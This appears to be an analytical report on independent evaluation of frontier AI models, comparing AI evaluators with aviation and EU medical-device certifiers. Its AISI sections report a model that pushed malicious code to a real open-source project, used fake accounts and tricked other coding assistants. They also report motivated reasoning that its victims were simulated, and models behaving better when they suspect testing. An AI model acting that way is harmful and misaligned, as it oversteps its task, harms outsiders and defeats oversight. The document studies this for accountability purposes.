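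METR also relied on Anthropic's researchers, who build the models, to explain what the internal figures meant. An evaluator who depends on such explanations may accept a misleading one, as the FAA's engineers did with MCAS. METR could compare several employees' answers with one another and with the records, which the FAA's engineers mostly did not do. It found that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI.

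It is harder to tell how much the evaluators relied on their own past work for developers. METR's founder came from OpenAI, and many similar organisations employ people who used to work at AI companies. Such experience may have helped METR know which records to request. No published research compares these evaluators' work with that of evaluators who had never worked for a developer, so the study does not show whether an evaluator needs to employ former builders.

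It also does not show that outsiders could find a hidden fault in a model by examining how a company trained it, which is a different and probably harder task than estimating a trend. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Outsiders cannot repeat most of METR's analysis because they do not have the evidence behind it.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

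On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, announced on 16 November, names four evaluators with different tasks.

Apollo Research has the most detailed brief. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods OpenAI uses to control them or their successors. They will ask whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. For the first stage, they will see selected unreleased models, earlier versions of models saved during training, and some of the training data. They will also talk to researchers who can explain what the team finds.

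Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will examine how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms in unusual detail. The work will last six weeks, starting in early December. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI has not released, and can read the models' unedited reasoning, selected internal tests and many records of earlier tests. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to employee-level access. OpenAI approves the individuals who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. It pays for computing power but not for the assessment itself.

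METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities. The work will be a harder test of its competence than the Anthropic study, because it will have to interpret training records and look for failures that OpenAI's tests may have missed. OpenAI also intends to have METR assess its monitoring systems.

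Goodfire, which makes tools for studying the internal workings of AI models, will use them to help OpenAI monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI. He considers all four evaluators good choices and is glad that OpenAI is letting them in voluntarily, but he does not think the agreements fulfil Altman's promise.

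Other critics agree with him about the promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have permission to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. She said interviews matter because employees "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators over time, and that evaluators can ask to speak to employees it has not approved in advance.

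Such approval could deter employees from raising problems with evaluators. Under Apollo's terms, if an employee who is not on the list contacts its team, the team has to bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee who thinks managers are hiding a fault is unlikely to want those managers told. The FAA's rules for Boeing had a similar weakness, since authorised employees generally had to raise a problem inside the company first. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to control who discusses trade secrets with visitors, but it could protect those secrets by approving topics rather than people.

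### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

In September, Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the private negotiations who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

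Timing was another difference. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's September principles for outside assessors gave the company a period to fix problems before the assessors published them. Computer security researchers often give companies such a period because publishing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. The case for delay is weaker when assessors find that a company's reasoning is poor or that its models are improving dangerously fast, because these findings don't give attackers a flaw to use.

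In its acceleration study, METR controlled its methods and conclusions and could freely publish its overall view of the risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including much of its analysis of what might slow further progress. METR could say where a redaction mattered and whether a conclusion depended on it, but readers still had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as METR put it.

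Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish admitted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive. Even people who do not care about Anthropic's profits have some reason to accept the redactions, because if rapid progress is dangerous, publishing how one company achieved it could spread the danger to others. But the redactions are also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell whether a particular one protected the public or the company.

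OpenAI's agreements are less restrictive in some respects and more restrictive in others. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious restriction, because METR's view of Anthropic depended heavily on models the public had never seen.

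A reader both sides trust could see the full evidence without making it public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee, which also hears disputes about access and redaction, is meant to be independent of the company's management, but it belongs to the foundation behind the company. Mowshowitz backs the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic's evidence. Congress has no stake in the company, though it might have more trouble judging the material or keeping it secret.

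### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On 9 October, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, October 2026). OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

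The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence does not show who is right, and OpenAI has not published its investigation. Korbak could have been doing his job and still have shared something he wasn't allowed to, and a company can also apply a confidentiality rule more strictly to people who cause it trouble. Either way, employees have learned that they may lose their jobs over how they deal with an outside evaluator. They may now say less, particularly where the rules are vague. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the terms of the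 November agreements unacceptable.

### Staff, donors and commercial links

People move between evaluators and developers in both directions. Barnes left OpenAI before founding METR. In 2025 Korbak worked at AISI and Balesni at Apollo, and both then joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise but also create conflicts of interest. OpenAI's protocols for embedded evaluators include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which address moves made soon after an assessment.

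The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks these ties are so extensive that they undermine the evaluators' claim to be independent. His *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) examines the twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum, an association that includes METR and Transluce and has called for evaluators to be meaningfully independent. He notes that Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, was a founding adviser to Transluce. The head of another member, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics and later ran the AI programme at a charity that funds work in the field.

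Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to do good and has long worried about AI. Bak-Coleman describes a circle in which billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among all three. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested early in Anthropic and is the main donor behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety research. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and went to work for Anthropic.

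Bak-Coleman asks readers to imagine oil companies whose investors fund charities that fund the inspectors. He expects evaluators' defenders to reply that some donors have moved their shares into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold theirs. He considers this irrelevant because the structure would make a reasonable person doubt the result, whatever the individuals' motives. He takes that standard from METR's own policy on conflicts of interest, under which staff are to write down every conflict and ask whether an outsider who read the full list would trust the assessment materially less.

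The evaluators address conflicts of interest mostly through rules. METR and Transluce refuse payment from the companies for these assessments and publish the conditions they work under. Apollo insisted on the right to explain the limits of its access. These rules address fees and hidden restrictions better than they address the influence of donors, friends and a shared outlook. METR's test also has a weakness, because METR itself decides what a reasonable outsider would think.

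Bak-Coleman shows that the ties exist but does not show that they have changed a finding. If the ties made evaluators lenient, METR probably would not have told the public in May that Anthropic's argument was inadequate. METR's finding of rapid acceleration is weaker evidence against leniency, because it could impress investors as well as worry the public, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The donors' outlook could also make evaluators less lenient. People who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe may look hardest for signs of one and spend less time on harms such as fraud or discrimination.

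Some evaluators have more direct commercial links. In October, Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as one of its evaluators. The same announcement said that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it. In December 2025 the two companies had announced a joint business group and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping clients adopt the products of a company it evaluates. Similarly, Andersen sold consultancy to Enron while auditing its accounts. Accenture may be too large to depend on Anthropic, but it would still have something to lose from a damaging report.

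Goodfire has ties to two competing developers. Anthropic invested in it in 2025, and OpenAI considered buying it for more than $5 billion, according to a report by The Information that Mowshowitz cites. Goodfire reportedly declined because it thought it could be more valuable without the sale, which could be either a commercial or a principled motive. It remains separate from OpenAI for now, but a company that might later sell itself to a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer. This conflict of interest matters less while Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's researchers find faults than it would if the public relied on Goodfire to say that a model was safe.

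Apollo may be reviewing its own work. It has helped OpenAI test training methods meant to stop models from scheming, and will now assess whether OpenAI's training encouraged models to subvert control. That experience should help its staff know where to look for problems, but it could also make them slower to conclude that a method they had studied, and perhaps helped to improve, does not work.

Evaluators who take no money still want to be invited back. Transluce hopes to do a fuller assessment at OpenAI in early 2027, with broader access, but the two have not yet agreed on that access. A harsh report on the pilot could put the fuller assessment at risk, and OpenAI would not have to give a reason. METR's experience is encouraging, since Anthropic gave it much deeper access within months of METR's critical review in May. But Anthropic had publicly committed to outside evaluation by then, and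 no law required it to choose METR again.

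## Government evaluators in Britain and the United States

METR and the other evaluators working inside Anthropic and OpenAI rely on the companies for access, and some rely on donors for money. A government can fund its evaluators from taxes and could pass a law requiring developers to give them access. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), are publicly funded but still depend largely on developers' consent for access. Neither builds frontier models. In July 2026, one of Anthropic's models attacked an outsider's software project during an AISI test. AISI and Anthropic each investigated, so it is possible to compare what a government evaluator and a developer could find out about the same conduct.

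### Staff and expertise

AISI is a research organisation within Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It got much of its expertise by hiring experienced people. Within months of its launch in November 2023, it had recruited leaders from Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. By May 2024 it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind. In 2025 AISI's recruitment pages listed funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and salaries of up to about £145,000. The top salary is high for a British civil servant but well below what developers pay leading researchers.

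AISI trains some models for research, though none near the frontier. In 2025 it worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute on a study of how many malicious documents it takes to corrupt a model during training. The largest model in the study had 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by current standards. In another project, one team trained models to hide their abilities and a second team tried to identify those models. This work gives staff experience of training models, but not at the scale or with the methods that developers now use.

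CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Department of Commerce. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and took its present name in June 2025. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute in 2024. The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to share access to models and exchange staff. They jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

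AISI has published much more than CAISI, and its results suggest that a government can become good at building tests and at elicitation. It has also tested four models, including an unreleased version of Claude Opus 4.5, in the role of coding assistant at an AI company, and found no confirmed case of a model sabotaging safety research (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*).

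The harder problem is keeping tests difficult enough. In May 2026, a new version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated networks, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It completed the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. AISI built a harder network. On 2 December, Kovacs (2026) reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra models had beaten it.

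Hiring evaluators from developers creates conflicts of interest. British civil servants must declare shares that could benefit from their official position, and must follow their department's instructions about keeping or selling them. American rules are stricter. It is generally a crime for federal employees to work on a matter in which they or their spouse have a financial interest, and ethics rules usually bar them from matters involving an employer they left within the past year. These rules do less to address the conflict that arises when evaluators hope for a future job with a developer.

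### The July 2026 incident

AISI had asked Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. To measure what an attacker could do with the model, AISI gave it internet access and ran it without Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking. On 28 July, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from its systems.

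In the most serious run, the model tried to reach its target through a real open-source project. It submitted malicious code, created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants into helping. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs with several models and found 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of them. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

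AISI had designed the test and Anthropic had built the model, so each had a reason to blame the other's work, but each admitted problems with its own. AISI acknowledged that its design choices had "to some degree" made the behaviour possible, according to The Record, and Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". They published their findings on the same day in October. They had discussed their results with each other first, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked independently. AISI is giving METR the transcripts for a separate review.

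During the test, Mythos 5 had called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether that belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. AISI's researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet access. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it whether an attack would harm anybody.

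After about four such statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that attacking would harm a real person and was outside its task. When the researchers let it keep working with all 16 statements, it still attacked in all 25 runs. When they then added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said that attacking would cause harm.

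AISI's researchers also collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence, though Anthropic had released the model that year. It also treated the maintainer's use of AI coding tools as a sign of a trap, though many real programmers use them. Every bad argument favoured the conclusion that let the model continue. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers concluded that the model was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning".

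To find out how common the behaviour was, they ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 8%, while two models never did. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it wrote that its tools' outputs were fabricated, and it might act differently on the real internet.

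Anthropic's parallel study examined the attack on the open-source project in detail and then the model's other unsanctioned actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts 9 of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 went beyond its task in ways that affected real people and organisations. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested but disagreed about why newer models behaved better.

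### What only Anthropic could see

AISI had better access than an ordinary customer. Its researchers could read the models' full reasoning and switch off safeguards against hacking. They suspected that training had favoured models that reason towards whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. But they could not test this properly, because they lacked data from Anthropic's training experiments and information about how it had trained Mythos 5.

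The same gap kept AISI from settling the question about newer models. In its simulations, the rate of attempted attacks fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. In Anthropic's own simulations, the share of runs with severely harmful actions also fell, from roughly 80% to about 30%, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The two tests measured different things, so the figures are not directly comparable.

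Better training could have produced the improvement, or the newer Anthropic models may have behaved well because they thought they were being checked. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, while the newer models did so much more often. An evaluator with access to the models' internal workings could help separate these explanations by repeating the experiment Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic would benefit commercially if better training were the explanation, but only Anthropic can check the training records.

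The companies also have far more material to search. While investigating separate incidents, in which Claude models broke into real systems because of a faulty test set-up, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, including records from training. When iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, AISI had scanned around 40,000 of its past test transcripts. No government institute could have found a pattern that appeared only in Anthropic's training records unless Anthropic had shared them.

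But having the records did not guarantee that Anthropic would find every problem. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Its staff then found a set of transcripts that the search had missed while they were gathering material to show METR, which led them to a fourth incident. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved the developer's own search.

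On this evidence, lack of access limited AISI more than not building frontier models did. Editing a model's notes and comparing its answers with its actions takes skill in designing experiments, which AISI's staff clearly have. Whether they could interpret frontier training records without help is less certain, because they have had little chance to try.

AISI also relied on Anthropic's technology. Its researchers ran the simulations in a version of Anthropic's Petri and used Claude Opus 5 to create the scenarios' responses and classify the results. An Anthropic model still came out worst of the eight, despite any bias the grader may have had in the company's favour.

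The incident also exposed a weakness in AISI's safeguards for dangerous tests. In April, AISI had reported that an AI agent inside one of its sealed test environments identified AISI as the organisation running it and reconstructed some of AISI's research activities. After the July incident, AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI resumed most of its work about two months later, with tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring. Developers had similar failures that summer, including OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face, so building frontier models does not seem to make an organisation better at containing them.

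### How much governments do in other industries

AISI's investigation shows that a government can do demanding work, but it doesn't show how much of that work a government should do. To answer that question, *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine systems for auditing risky products or companies, nearly all of them American. They include certification of aircraft, medical software and radio devices, audits of company accounts, and cybersecurity checks at nuclear plants.

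The study scored each industry on four main factors: how uncertain its risks are, how badly they could hurt outsiders, how much it costs to verify a company's claims, and how sensitive the information is. It also considered how many companies dominate the market, how rare the auditors' skills are, and how much attention the public pays. The measures were rough. For instance, the researchers used salaries to measure how rare a skill was and the number of news search results to measure public attention. They then looked at who designed each audit, who collected the evidence, who judged it, and who oversaw the auditors.

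Government bodies did more of the evaluation where the four main factors were high and a few companies dominated the market. They were heavily involved in aviation and nuclear cybersecurity, while private auditors collected and judged the evidence on radio devices. There are too many kinds of radio device for officials to check each one, and a mistake usually does less damage than in aviation or nuclear cybersecurity.

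Stein and colleagues therefore recommend that governments take a direct part in AI tests that concern critical risks, involve secrets or need deep access to a model. Private evaluators under public oversight could check companies' management and security, and run tests that need only ordinary access. The study estimates that a public body in a large jurisdiction, such as the United States or the European Union, might need hundreds of employees, assuming that a few developers release a manageable number of models. That number may be growing, since AISI's investigation of a single incident compared eight recent models from two companies.

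The study describes what governments do, and states that it did not measure whether the audits worked or establish what caused the differences. Aviation shows why this limitation matters. The study counts it as an industry in which public bodies are closely involved at every stage, but the FAA delegated most of the certification tasks on the 737 MAX to Boeing and lost some of the expertise it needed to check the results. A government may be formally responsible for an audit while the company's employees do most of the work. The estimate of hundreds of staff has the same limitation, because it reflects the size of existing agencies rather than the number of people needed to find the faults.

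### Access that developers can refuse

AISI's partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft are voluntary, so the companies can withhold models from it. On 1 September 2026, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first, though it had let similar American organisations test the model, according to a Financial Times report cited in IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release testing. British officials feared that American companies were becoming more protectionist. The British government replied that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra only the week before. But on 25 September, Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that AISI might not get either company's next models, which would be Anthropic's second refusal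 in a month.

Anthropic had given no public reason for the refusal when Mythos 5.1 came out. The launch came four weeks after AISI disclosed Mythos 5's attack, so the refusal could look like retaliation. But the American government had temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 in June, which might have made Anthropic more cautious about sharing the next version. Anthropic also kept working with AISI on the investigation, and AISI's researchers later included Mythos 5.1 in their experiments. Testing a model after its launch can still reveal faults, but too late to affect the decision to release it.

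The risk of losing access does not seem to have stopped AISI from publishing unfavourable results. On 28 September, three days after Kelly's article, it published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which found that OpenAI's new model attempted such attacks more often than its predecessors. However, outsiders cannot tell whether AISI has withheld other results.

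The American government has more power over developers. An executive order in June 2026 called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it did not require a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, after officials raised concerns that users could bypass their safeguards. IT Pro reports that Anthropic tightened the safeguards and offered the government more early access to get the controls lifted, and the models returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, an October analysis in Lawfare, argues that this is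 a licensing system in practice.

A developer is less likely to refuse an evaluator if the evaluator's government can block sales of the developer's models. CAISI's access may therefore be more secure than AISI's, even though both arrangements are officially voluntary. But the public knows very little about how the American system works. In early November, officials were still declining to release details, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Without those details, outsiders cannot judge whether the government is applying a consistent safety standard or treating some companies more harshly than others.

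### Industrial policy and government contracts

Governments want their own AI companies to succeed, and that can conflict with evaluating those companies' models. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick gave CAISI its current name in June 2025, he said that it would also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". That September, CAISI published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones. Lutnick used the evaluation to argue that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

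CAISI's conclusion may have been correct. AISI found in 2026 that the leading open models, including DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking abilities of the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. That supports the claim that they were behind, but the gap had narrowed from the six to ten months that AISI measured for most of 2025. Britain has less reason than the United States to exaggerate an American lead, though AISI depends on American developers for access.

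AISI's parent department has its own commercial aims. In July 2025 it signed an agreement with OpenAI to explore the use of the company's technology in public services and OpenAI investment in British data centres. The agreement also covered sharing technical information with AISI. Ministers who want investment may not welcome a report that one of the investor's models is unsafe, and they control AISI's budget. They can also influence the institute without suppressing a finding, by changing its priorities or choosing a more accommodating director.

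The American government is a major customer too. In July 2025 the Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A customer has good reason to test a product thoroughly, because it will suffer if the product fails. But evidence against a model may embarrass the officials who chose it, and a department that depends on the model may not want another part of the government to delay the next version.

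## Notified bodies and the certification of medical devices in Europe

Government employees test AI models at AISI and CAISI, whereas the European Union relies mainly on notified bodies to assess medical devices. These are organisations that member states designate to certify products and that manufacturers choose and pay. Notified bodies assess pacemakers, artificial hips and breast implants without making any of them. The EU's AI Act also relies on them to assess some AI systems. Their best-known failure involved the French manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which secretly filled breast implants with unapproved silicone for more than seven years while the German company TÜV Rheinland certified its work.

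### How notified bodies work

A manufacturer cannot sell a device in the EU without a CE marking, which indicates that the device meets EU safety requirements. *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, by Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, explains that manufacturers of low-risk devices can attach the marking themselves, but riskier devices need a notified body's approval. These organisations are called "notified" because a member state judges them competent and notifies the European Commission. According to ANSM, the French regulator, France had only one notified body for medical devices under the current rules until it designated a second in April 2024. But a manufacturer can use a notified body in any member state, and the resulting certificate is valid in all of them.

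The notified body examines the manufacturer's quality system, which is its set of procedures for design, purchasing, production and checking. For the riskiest devices, it also reviews the technical file on the design. It then periodically audits the manufacturer to see whether it still follows its procedures. The manufacturer compiles the safety evidence and, as *From embodiment to evidence* points out, does not have to publish it.

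Notified bodies acquire much of their expertise by hiring people from the industry. Under the Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017, a product reviewer needs a relevant degree and four years' experience in healthcare products or related work. Two of those years must involve designing, making, testing or using the kind of technology under review. The notified body must also have clinicians permanently available, and it can consult outside specialists, but its own employees make the final decision. It may not sell advice to the manufacturers it assesses, and employees who used to work for a manufacturer may not assess that manufacturer for three years.

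These rules resemble the view that an AI evaluator must employ people who have built frontier models but need not build them itself. However, the EU also accepts experience of testing or using a device, so a surgeon who has implanted artificial hips can qualify without having designed one.

### How PIP deceived its certifier

PIP told TÜV that it filled its implants with medical silicone from the American supplier Nusil. To save money, it filled many of them with a much cheaper industrial silicone instead. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen date the decision to around 2000, but a criminal investigation found that PIP began using the industrial gel in October 2002. Because PIP used both gels and followed no pattern, a woman could not find out which one she had without surgery.

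TÜV approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine the design. PIP submitted the design on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate 19 days later.

Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV visited the factory eight times, always by appointment, and never tested an implant. When PIP's employees heard an audit was coming, they hid the unapproved gel and deleted purchases of it from the company's computer records.

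But investigators found that PIP had not falsified its records of purchases from Nusil. The records showed purchases falling steeply from 2002, with none in 2004. That year PIP made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. TÜV's auditors checked the purchasing department in November 2004 and did not act on the discrepancy.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, by contrast, write that PIP falsified invoices to make it look as though it had bought the expected amount of medical gel. If that was all that happened, even a careful auditor might have missed the fraud. But the French courts that ruled against TÜV relied on the investigators' finding that the purchasing records and accounts for Nusil gel were genuine.

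TÜV argued that comparing purchases with production was not simple, because an auditor would have had to pick out one gel among many raw materials, count only the implants that used it, and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Old stock could explain one year of low purchases, but it poorly explains why purchases had been falling since 2002 when production had risen sharply. The court also noted that TÜV could have asked Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

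Testing the implants would probably also have exposed the fraud. Even if only a quarter had contained the wrong gel, a laboratory testing ten at random would have had about a 94% chance of finding at least one.

The French regulator received information about possible problems in 2009. Its inspectors visited PIP's factory on 16 and 17 March 2010 and found that the company was not using the approved gel. TÜV suspended its certificates, and PIP went into liquidation on 30 March. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. Health authorities recommended removal because the implants could rupture early and the gel could cause inflammation. In France alone, more than 18,600 women had them removed, according to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists' *How Lobbying Blocked European Safety Checks For Dangerous Medical Implants*.

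PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, received a four-year prison sentence for fraud. Since the company was bankrupt, many of the women sued TÜV.

### The rulings on TÜV's liability

Elisabeth Schmitt, who received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law at the time had required TÜV to do. The court's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not meet the requirements, the notified body had to take all necessary steps. The court added that notified bodies do this work to protect patients, though whether patients can claim damages depends on national law.

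Schmitt lost her case in Germany that June. The court found no proof that TÜV knew, or should have known, about PIP's fraud before her operation.

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen identify a weakness in the Schmitt judgment. A notified body has to investigate further only when it has a warning sign, but an auditor who always announces visits is unlikely to find signs of fraud. The purchasing records overcame this problem in France, because TÜV's auditors could have seen the warning sign during an ordinary visit.

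The French courts took a long time to reach that conclusion. A court in Toulon held TÜV liable in 2013, but an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed the decision in 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned that ruling in 2018 because the appeal judges had not considered whether the accounts would have revealed the fraud, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house of parliament. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that in February 2021, in a separate case, the Aix court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 each to more than 13,000 women. Three months later, a Paris court also found TÜV at fault, but only for the period from September 2006.

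On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation confirmed that TÜV had been negligent. In *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023), it rejected the date from which the Paris court had held TÜV responsible, because the purchasing records had already justified an unannounced visit before 2006. It also rejected the Aix court's date of April 2001, because PIP had not yet started using the wrong gel. It sent the cases to an appeal court in Lyon to settle what TÜV owed.

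Other French rulings have followed the same reasoning. In January 2024 a court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 plaintiffs, most of them British, according to Implant-Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). That is over €16,500 each on average. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further Cour de cassation decisions that year holding that a certifier could be liable for failing to make inspections that might have exposed the defect.

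TÜV Rheinland maintains that its job was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the implants. It points out in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud. Courts in Germany, Belgium, Italy and Spain have dismissed claims against it. TÜV could be both a victim and negligent, since PIP lied to its auditors and the auditors failed to follow up on what they could see.

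### A fictitious hip implant

In 2012 reporters from the medical journal *BMJ* and *The Daily Telegraph* posed as representatives of a Chinese manufacturer that wanted to sell an artificial hip in Europe. Medical experts had written its specifications to resemble those of a metal-on-metal hip that its maker had recalled as dangerous. The reporters asked notified bodies to certify the artificial hip.

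EVPU, a Slovak notified body, told undercover reporters that its "price is good" and its work "very fast", and provisionally approved their design. A Czech notified body also gave provisional approval. According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, one representative said they were on the side of manufacturers, not patients, and the fee depended on whether the device passed. Cohen (2012), in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*, describes a sales pitch in Seoul by a company that called itself the exclusive partner of a Czech notified body. One of its employees said, "We only focus on how to help our clients."

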